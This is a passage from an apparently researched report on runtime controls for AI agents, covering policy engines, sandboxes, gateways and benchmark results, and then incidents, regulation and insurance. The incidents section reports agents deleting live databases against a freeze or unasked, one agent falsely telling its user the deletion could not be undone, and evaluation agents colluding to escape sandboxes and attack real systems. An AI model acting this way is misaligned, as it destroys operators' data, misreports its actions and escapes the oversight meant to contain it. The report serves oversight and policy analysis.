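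Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic wanted to replace these prompts. The testers also worked on other people's projects, where a mistake had no consequences for them. A programmer protecting her company's database would probably refuse more often. The decline during a session is more convincing because every tester worked under the same artificial conditions, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

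Users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

For the shop, this suggests keeping approvals rare. If the supervisor has to confirm every $15 refund, the $4,000 one will arrive after hundreds that were fine. The $500 threshold saves her attention for the few requests that need it. Software has to apply that threshold reliably, and a policy engine can do so.

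### The refund rule as code

In Cedar, Amazon's policy language, the shop's rule takes a few lines (the names are shortened here):

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"shop"
)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 500 ||
  principal.role == "supervisor"
};
```

The *principal* is whoever makes the request. The rule lets anybody refund up to $500 and lets a supervisor refund any amount. Nothing in it permits the agent's $4,000 refund, so the engine blocks the request no matter how persuasive the customer was. A supervisor who agrees with the customer can issue the refund under her own login.

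The rule works only if the engine correctly identifies the agent. If the shop runs its agent under a supervisor's account, the engine will approve the $4,000. Vendors have therefore begun to give agents their own accounts. For example, Microsoft announced a preview of agent identities, called Entra Agent ID, in May 2025.

Translating a written rule into code can also change it. Amazon Web Services' *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that lets one named user issue refunds of "$500 or less". But the Cedar rule below it tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, and a shop would soon notice it. A mistake that permits too much could go unnoticed for a long time, because customers don't complain about refunds they receive.

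Companies with hundreds of written rules will want a model to translate them into code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that such translations usually come with no guarantee of correctness. A correct translation would have to match the written rule in every situation the system can reach, and nobody can check that directly while the rule is ambiguous. In practice, one system that used a model to write rules produced only 71% of the necessary ones, according to Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

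The engine may also lack the facts it needs. According to AWS's documentation, Amazon's service gives a rule only the caller's identity and the inputs of the tool call. The refund rule can't compare the refund with the price the customer paid unless the price is one of those inputs. The rule also checks each call separately, so eight refunds of $500 would all pass. Stockbrokers' systems deal with the same problem by adding each new order to the customer's earlier ones.

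Some newer engines do keep a record. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, first released in February 2026, notes which messages and results may have influenced each later action. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One of them reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside the company, may have been influenced by untrusted text, and may carry secret information. The last two conditions are labels that an action inherits from everything it depends on. If an agent reads a stranger's document, opens a confidential file and then tries to email an outsider, the email meets all three conditions.

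FORGE can also apply the Bell–LaPadula rules. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent access to files labelled from Unclassified to Top Secret and asked it to summarise a document that contained injected instructions. When the only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the Bell–LaPadula rules enforced, it leaked nothing in five trials and still completed the harmless version of the task each time. The test was very small, and the harmless task did not require the agent to send information to a lower classification level, the step that caused problems for military users.

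### Sandboxes, gateways and coverage

A sandbox is a poor way to limit refunds. It can stop the agent's process from opening the shop's payroll files or contacting an unknown website, but if it lets the process contact the payment company, it can't block a $4,000 refund while allowing a $40 one, because both requests go to the same address. Sandboxes are more useful for coding agents, which run commands whose effects are hard to predict from reading them.

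*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, combines a sandbox with a policy engine. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the files and holds back the command's network requests. It then checks what the command did against the policy and either makes the changes permanent or discards them. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. It stopped every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope. They excluded attacks that involved systems Tether could not trace or that broke no rule about the flow of data.

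A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that Amazon's service checks every request passing through its gateway before the agent can use the tool. This kind of gateway can therefore apply the refund rule, while one that only compares network addresses with a list cannot.

How much a gateway or any other check covers depends on where it sits. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, published in November 2026, listed 15 ways in which an agent's decision can turn into an action. They worked out which of the 15 each position could check:

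- a basic gateway: 1
- the agent program's own permission system: 5
- a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system: 13

They then tested real products with a fixed set of 15 actions and used a separate sensor to record what happened. The agent's own permission system and a gateway together checked 7 of the 15. A kernel control also checked 7. From its position it could in theory have checked far more, but the product did not monitor them all.

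The test actions represented only four of the 15 ways an agent can act, and Toyoda and colleagues did not measure how often real agents use each one, so these numbers don't show that half of what agents do goes unchecked. The shop's agent, which has three tools and cannot run its own programs, may act in only one or two of these ways, and a gateway could cover them completely. The results are worrying for a coding agent. The numbers also don't measure whether a check makes the right decision. For example, a control in the kernel can detect which file a program opens but not which tool call led to it, so it could cover the refund without being able to identify it as a refund.

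Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access is therefore still the hardest to meet. The guarantee that Palumbo and colleagues give for FORGE depends on meeting this requirement and on the accuracy of the facts FORGE receives.

### Effects on task success

In customer service, the evidence so far suggests that checks don't keep agents from finishing their work, a concern that might make companies hesitate to add them. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline part of τ²-Bench, where the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures they observed, the agent left a wrong entry in the database and no tool reported an error.

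They added four *gates*, small programs that look up the relevant records before the agent changes anything and refuse the change if it breaks a rule. Unlike Amazon's engine, such a gate could compare the shop's $4,000 refund with the price of the camera. The agent, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, attempted 50 tasks five times each. With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Two models with the gates solved it in all 16 attempts, but no configuration without gates solved it more than once in 16.

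Most of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly. Both gates are deterministic, so they always make the same decision on the same request, but that decision can still be wrong.

The gates helped less with a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. They found no benefit in the shop part of the benchmark, where the tools already block forbidden changes. The gates were also tested on the same tasks they were written for, and the study did not try stating their rules more forcefully in the prompt, which might have produced some of the gain.

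FORGE's results were similar when Palumbo and colleagues ran the airline and shop tasks with newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the shop tasks. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points in the airline tasks, while Gemini lost 1.5. With 32 agents running at once, a typical decision took less than a millisecond, so delay is not a reason to omit such a check.

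Protection against prompt injection interfered more with the agent's work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to redirect an agent, FORGE cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%. But even without any attack, the agent completed only 62.5% of its tasks, about a quarter fewer than the 83.7% it completed without FORGE. Under a stricter policy, it completed 33.2%.

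The difference probably comes from the kind of rule. An airline's policy states which cancellations are forbidden, so an agent that attempts one has made a mistake, and the refusal gives it a chance to correct itself. A policy against prompt injection has to restrict actions partly based on where their information came from, so it can also block legitimate work, which often starts from a stranger's email or web page.

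### Which products have which controls

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Of the products, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while it worked and 14 let someone write policies for it. In 5 of 14 production policy layers, enforcement depended entirely on the model following the policy, an approach none of the academic proposals relied on. That fraction is approximate because the survey names only four of the five layers.

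How a policy is enforced depends largely on who writes it. Ordinary users of the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor write instructions in plain language, which the model may or may not follow. Developers and administrators can write configuration files or code that a deterministic engine applies. Wang and colleagues conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default and have no easy way to improve it. A small shop that sets up its agent by typing in its refund policy is in the same position.

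The survey also reported that no product used a second model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. This is out of date, and arguably already was in April, since Anthropic had released auto mode, which uses such a model, as a preview in March. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, except for users who had chosen another setting. It remained optional for large organisations and for customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month, but in an October update it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change.

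Auto mode sends only some actions to the checker. In the March version, Claude Code could read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because programmers can review and undo such edits. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Sandboxing varies more between agents. Wang and colleagues report that in April 2026, Codex ran in a container without network access by default, while Aider, an open-source coding agent, had no sandbox. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but laborious to maintain because each new capability needs configuring.

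On cloud platforms, developers have to set up a policy engine themselves. AWS instructs them to create an engine, attach it to a gateway and set it to enforce its decisions. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* shows that Cedar checks are optional in Strands, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's Agent 365 routes registered tools through a gateway that applies policies, and its Foundry service can check both tool calls and their results, according to Toyoda and colleagues.

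The table shows how far each control has got in products, leaving aside what laws or insurers require.

| Control | Stage in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Written | Instruction files in Claude Code and Cursor |
| Human approval | Default in many coding agents | Claude Code's default until August 2026, and still its fallback |
| Second model as checker | Default in part of one major product | Claude Code on individual and team plans since August 2026 |
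| Policy engine | Enforceable | Amazon's service, if a developer attaches it |
| Sandbox | Default in some coding agents | On in Codex, optional in Claude Code, absent from Aider |
| Gateway that checks tool calls | Enforceable | Amazon's and Microsoft's services |

None of these controls has reached the refused stage, because an agent still runs without them. The second model moved fastest, going from preview to default in about five months. It requires no work from the user and removes an annoyance, whereas a policy engine needs somebody to write the rules. But it is also the least predictable of the controls outside the agent, unlike the browser checks that became defaults, which were exact.

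### Rules that depend on meaning

Suppose the supervisor refuses the $4,000 refund because the customer's file contains a note about suspected fraud, and the customer asks the agent why. The shop's handbook tells staff to share only what is appropriate. A program can stop the agent from sending the note itself, or anything from a field marked "internal", but it cannot determine whether "we need to look at your claim more closely" is tactful or gives the suspicion away. Schneider's monitors can enforce a rule only if there is an identifiable step at which it is broken, and two experienced employees might disagree about whether that reply breaks the rule.

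How many rules are like this? Hong and colleagues went through 126 requirements from three benchmarks and found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple measures, such as checking a call's inputs or asking the user to confirm. The rest fell into four groups:

- rules about tone, such as staying neutral
- rules against making things up
- rules about the order of a conversation
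- rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it

The 74% probably overstates the share of rules that code could enforce in an ordinary company handbook. Hong's team had to choose benchmarks with checkable rules, and of the 80 they reviewed, 85% had none or only vague goals such as refusing anything "unsafe". They also had a model write the medical rules and asked it to make them verifiable. The benchmarks with general, machine-checkable rules were all for agents with a narrow job, such as booking flights. Nobody can list the rules in advance for an assistant that does whatever its owner asks.

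A company can sometimes replace a vague rule with an exact one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A machine can enforce this rule, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I'd like some money back for the delay". The secrecy rules caused the same problem for the officer who couldn't send her unclassified "yes".

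Adding more exact rules doesn't solve it either. *AgentTrust* (2026) started with 170 rules for spotting dangerous actions, then added more that people wrote while looking at examples of the attacks. The new rules helped with threats that always contain the same telltale text. They did not help at all with threats that depend on meaning, because the harmful and harmless versions used the same words, so a rule that blocked the harmful version also blocked the harmless one. Sistla and colleagues likewise accept that no formal check can stop purely semantic attacks without also blocking too much useful work.

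Several recent systems therefore divide the work between code and a model. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to extract facts from text, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed rules make the decision. This makes the decision predictable, but it will still be wrong if the model extracts a wrong fact.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that uses code to check the recorded facts and a model to check the conversation, for example for whether the customer asked for the change. In telephone support tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 points. In airline tasks, four of six agents improved on that measure and two got worse. The system lets a change through unchecked after sending the agent back twice, so it is closer to advice than to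 a technical control.

*Sapien* (2026) gives the model less power. Its policies are ordinary code, but a rule can include a yes-or-no question for a model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model sees only the texts it needs to compare, and its answer can only add restrictions to those in the code. For the shop, the code could limit the agent to refunds of up to $500, paid to the card used for the purchase, and a model could then judge whether the customer's story makes sense. A customer who fooled the model would get at most $500 back on his own card, and the $4,000 would still need the supervisor's approval.

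## Incidents, guidance, law and insurance now acting on AI agents

A company can usually leave all of these controls out of its agent without breaking a law. As of December 2026, the strongest pressure to install them comes from accidents, and mostly affects companies that have just had one. Governments have published detailed advice but made little of it compulsory. New laws mainly require the developers of the largest models to publish plans and report incidents, and insurers seem more willing to exclude AI losses than to tell customers how to prevent them.

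### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which lets people build and host apps by describing them. He had put the project under a freeze, so nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

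The freeze was only a written rule, because the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would separate the development database from the live one, make changes easier to undo and add a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation became standard for all new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. In Replit's current documentation, *Development and production* states that the agent cannot modify the live database and instead reads a copy that accepts no changes.

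The agent can still change the live database indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit takes any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, and applies them to the live one. Replit warns about changes that could destroy data and waits for the user to approve them. This prompt appears only at publication, so users may read it more carefully than the frequent prompts in a coding session.

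On April 24, 2026, another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Abdelwahab for the hosting company Railway, the agent had found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the database without being asked. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project.

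Railway already had a safeguard against this. If a customer deleted a database through the website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. But deletions that programs requested directly took effect at once. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it put its best checks in front of the component that failed. Railway restored PocketOS's data and has now extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the backups, which had also appeared to be gone. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that Cursor and Anthropic had not commented.

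A delay doesn't block the agent's action, so it is weaker than the controls in the previous section, but it works whatever the agent's reason for the deletion, and nobody has to write a policy. It doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger. Railway has not yet fixed the problem with the token. Abdelwahab wrote only that the company would look again at how it presents the choice, because the easiest route gave customers a token with more access than they needed.

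Railway changed its deletion rule for all customers within days. After American voters' records were exposed, Amazon took almost six years to block public access to new cloud storage by default. Amazon was probably slower because many websites depended on public storage, whereas few programs depend on a deletion being irreversible.

The changes at Replit and Railway protect only those companies' customers. A television studio that runs its own servers has no hosting company to change the default for it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

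### Agents that got out of tests

The most publicised incidents happened at AI developers and testers. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI did not discover the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

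OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the runs resume case by case under stricter rules, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Any run that executes model-written code now needs a stronger sandbox. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet so that breaking one component should not be enough to get out. It also removed shared services that an agent might exploit and reduced the number of permissions that are always active.

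OpenAI previously monitored the runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all evaluations and all training by trial and error in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs themselves, far more than the policy engines in the previous section need.

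The new monitoring is also slow compared with those engines. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An hour is much better than a week, but Knight Capital's orders ran for 45 minutes and the PocketOS agent needed nine seconds. Only the sandboxes and network limits could stop something that fast.

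OpenAI told reporters that the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had also concluded in early August that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. The policy committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023.

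Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped the models from running code, so the incident clearly caused that restriction. The extra monitoring of Astra followed the finding about its hacking ability. Either could have caused the two-week pause in training. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident while testing how well models could hack. On July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all related evaluations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no known harm. AISI had turned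 off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the incident does not show what the public versions of these models would do.

In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI researchers replayed the scenario with Mythos 5 and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This is another reason not to rely on an instruction in the prompt, at least for a model with its safeguards off. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave differently in real use.

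By the autumn, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also reported that models had left their test environments and reached real systems. These incidents gave the best-known developers a direct reason to improve their own sandboxes. An online shop with a refund agent has less reason to worry about such incidents, because its agent isn't trying to break into anything and was probably never given the means. The database deletions are closer to what could happen to an ordinary company.

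### Voluntary guidance

The break-ins prompted governments to publish advice, starting with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on August 20. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the guidance. The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they deploy it, and not to rely only on the safeguards in the model or the agent program. For riskier uses, it recommends a strong sandbox and a network that allows only listed connections. Each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that cover only its task and expire quickly where possible. Organisations should also be able to halt an agent at once.

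This advice would have helped PocketOS, because an expired token, or one limited to the test environment, could not have been used to delete the live database. The NCSC is still preparing the formal guidance that will replace this interim advice.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices. They call today's agents "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the US government's preferred term for what most people call AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. Because of the terminology and the intended audience, a shop looking for advice on its refund agent might overlook the document.

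The first practice covers technical controls. The agencies recommend least privilege, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and a monitored gateway for any connections an agent needs. Agents should run on machines that the developer discards after one use, and communicate with each other only through intended channels. The agencies also want a written policy for responding to specified scenarios and infrastructure that enforces it automatically, which in effect turns a written rule into a technical control. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls often.

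The remaining practices deal with detecting, containing and reporting incidents. The agencies define a *control incident* as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's explicit or implicit rules. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker instructs the agent. If the shop's agent pays the $4,000 refund on its own initiative, that could be a control incident, but if it pays because of a customer's hidden instructions, it is not. The shop loses the same amount either way, so a company that counted only control incidents would underestimate its losses from agents.

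Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the agencies' document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The agencies also caution developers against relying only on AI to restrain AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to do almost exactly this because the tests generate too much data for people to read. OpenAI's new monitoring is mostly automated, but its sandboxes and network limits don't depend on a model's judgement.

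Policy engines need a way to identify agents, and NIST is also working on that. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing login and permission standards could work for agents. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*, NIST also wanted ideas on auditing agents, proving afterwards which agent did what, and limiting prompt injection. By late October its staff had published the second post in a series on the subject, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Microsoft already sells agent identities to companies, so the products are ahead of the guidance.

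NIST's *control overlays*, which adapt its main catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, could eventually have more force. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. Federal agencies must already apply the catalogue to their systems, so the White House could easily make an overlay compulsory, as it did with laptop encryption. For now, a company that ignores the overlays, the ten practices or the British advice faces no penalty.

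### Duties to document and duties to enforce

Most new AI law requires developers to describe their safeguards but doesn't require the safeguards themselves.

| Law | Duty to document or report | Duty to control | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Assess serious risks and report serious incidents | Reduce those risks, by means the developer chooses | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
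| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Keep logs and technical records | Let people oversee and stop the system, and protect it from attack | Originally August 2026, since postponed |
| State laws on the largest models | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No particular control, though California can penalise developers that break their own framework | January 2026 in California |

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that sorts job applicants falls under the rules for high-risk uses because the Act lists hiring as one. The shop's refund agent probably doesn't, so the shop's main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine.

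The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses come closest to requiring runtime controls. A person must be able to interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button, and the system must record events automatically. But the Act doesn't require a check before each action, so a company could comply by providing a stop button even if nobody presses it in time to prevent harm. The EU has amended the Act to give companies more time to prepare. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 set December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

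Developers of the most capable general models have a broader duty to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control over a model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission considers this duty to last from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. It has begun by asking developers for information about their security, outside testing and monitoring.

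Lawyers disagree about whether these powers apply to a model that is still being tested. Gianmarco Gori, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product law, built around placing something on the market, whereas the models in the summer's incidents had not necessarily been placed on any market. If the AI Office can only withdraw products, it can do little when an unreleased model breaks into a real company. The Commission's reading would let it do more, because a duty that starts with training also covers testing.

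In May 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act requires. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, wants regulators to go beyond reporting and specify which measures they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Browser makers' handling of careless certificate authorities shows how effective such enforcement powers can be.

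European product liability rules may add some pressure. A new directive, which EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its maker. Gori notes that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Courts will have to decide whether a developer whose agent escaped can use this defence or must show what it did to prevent the escape. If courts ask for proof, records from a runtime control would be useful evidence.

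California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models, as *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute explains. The institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of encryption in hospitals partly supports this view, since the US health department wrote its rule in 2003 and is still arguing with software companies about which kinds of encryption should count.

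But developers who write their own rules can write weak ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, but a developer that promises only to "consider appropriate isolation" would run little risk of a fine. The SEC also let brokers choose their own limits on share orders, but it required them to install automatic checks, which none of the three states requires. The states' laws also cover developers, so a company that only uses an agent has no duties under them.

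California is trying to establish a stronger duty in court. On November 16, 2026, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A victory would make missing controls expensive without a new law, and a judge would have to address which safeguards were adequate. But the case is less than a month old, and a settlement could leave that question open. A settlement would help other companies most if it included a detailed account of the missing controls, as Knight Capital's did.

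The federal proposals wouldn't fill the gap soon. One bill mentioned by CyberScoop's Johnson would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI. Its role would be roughly that of aircraft accident investigators, who can recommend controls but not require them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. His proposal concerns how companies develop models and wouldn't directly address an agent that has too much access to a customer's database.

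### Insurers and exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so a loss caused by an agent might or might not have been covered. Insurers call this *silent* cover, and they are now removing much of it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* by Fenwick, a law firm that advises policyholders, the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Some insurers have gone further in policies that protect company directors or cover employment disputes, excluding claims arising from any use of AI.

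These exclusions leave customers with the loss, so customers have a reason to prevent it. But the exclusions don't reward better controls, because a company loses its cover whether it uses a policy engine or relies on a sentence in a prompt. Many customers may also not notice the change until they make a claim, because insurers sometimes narrow a definition instead of adding an obvious exclusion. Cyber policies have changed least, and Fenwick still considers them the steadiest source of cover for AI losses. A company may therefore be insured if its agent leaks a database, but may not be if the agent gives ruinous advice.

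There is little public evidence that insurers demand specific controls for agents, the way cyber insurers demanded multi-factor login. Fenwick mentions extra scrutiny, higher premiums and new questions on application forms, but no control that a customer must have. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes what underwriters should ask: how much authority the company has given the agent, which systems it can change, what controls govern it and who must approve its actions. Zhu, an engineer at New York University, thinks an agent's autonomy should be one of the main factors in the price. The paper doesn't show that insurers already work this way.

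The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures agents, has made the clearest attempt to link insurance to controls. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers six areas, including security and reliability, and calls for companies to prevent unauthorised tool calls. A company that wants AIUC's certificate therefore needs some kind of runtime control. But certification is voluntary, and AIUC earns money when companies decide they need it. Certificates also have limits, as the payment card industry showed when assessors approved Heartland Payment Systems in the same year that thieves stole its card data.

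AIUC's commercial interest matters for its figures too. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC's researchers estimate over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies that neither include nor exclude AI. They also describe a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe event could cause about $100 billion in direct losses. For comparison, insured losses from the September 11, 2001 attacks exceeded $40 billion.

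Figures from other companies are less dramatic. Willis, an insurance broker, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved away from silent cover, towards either explicitly covering AI or excluding it completely. If that is right, the hidden share of the exposure should be shrinking. In a 2026 survey by Gallagher, another broker, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. That figure doesn't show how large the losses were or whether an agent caused any of them. The brokers' figures are independent of AIUC but not of the insurance industry, because brokers also earn money from new kinds of cover.

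*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report behind those figures, argues that insurers have often helped new technologies spread by pricing risks and passing on good practice. It also argues that policies covering billions of dollars in AI losses are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It proposes that insurers collect data on incidents, agree on standards, and monitor customers after selling a policy. The report's co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the research institute GovAI also publishes it.

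One of their examples is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists, starting in the 1980s, studied malpractice claims that insurers had finished handling. They found that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems that better monitors could have caught. Such monitors soon became standard in operating theatres. The example is encouraging because the claims pointed to a particular technical control, but it depended on a large file of similar accidents, which insurers don't yet have for AI agents.

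The public record contains few losses caused by an AI agent taking an action. Zhu's timeline of events relevant to insuring agents includes a tribunal's ruling against Air Canada over a chatbot's wrong answer, an action by a US regulator, and several tests and disclosures by researchers and AI developers. None of these is such a loss. The two largest cases that Rosanes describes weren't caused by an agent's actions either. In one, a solar installer is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries made false claims about its business. In the other, criminals imitating executives on video calls persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS are closer to the losses an insurer needs to price, but both customers got their data back.

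Models also change every few months, so an insurance claim from 2025 may be little help in assessing an agent running on a 2027 model. Anaesthetists, by contrast, could learn from accidents that were years old. Many companies use models from the same few developers, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Both problems, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges, make it harder for an insurer to know which control would have prevented a loss.

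Zhu replies that cyber insurance also grew before insurers had a long history of claims, helped by scenarios and limits on payouts. That precedent shows that insurers can sell the cover, but it is less reassuring about whether they will improve security, because cyber insurers had little effect on their customers' defences before the surge in ransomware.

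## When and how runtime controls on agents are likely to become standard

Cyber insurers did little to improve security for most of their first twenty years and then suddenly became strict, so the history of one rule is a poor guide to what will happen with AI agents. Comparing several rules at least gives a range for how long written rules take to become technical controls, and some idea of what separated the rules that made the change quickly from those that stalled.

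### Fifteen rules and their dates

A dash means that the rule has not reached the stage.

| Rule | Written | Enforceable | Required | Default | Refused | Main trigger | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy labels | 1967 at the latest | About 1969 | – | – | – | Military demand | Rare on ordinary computers |
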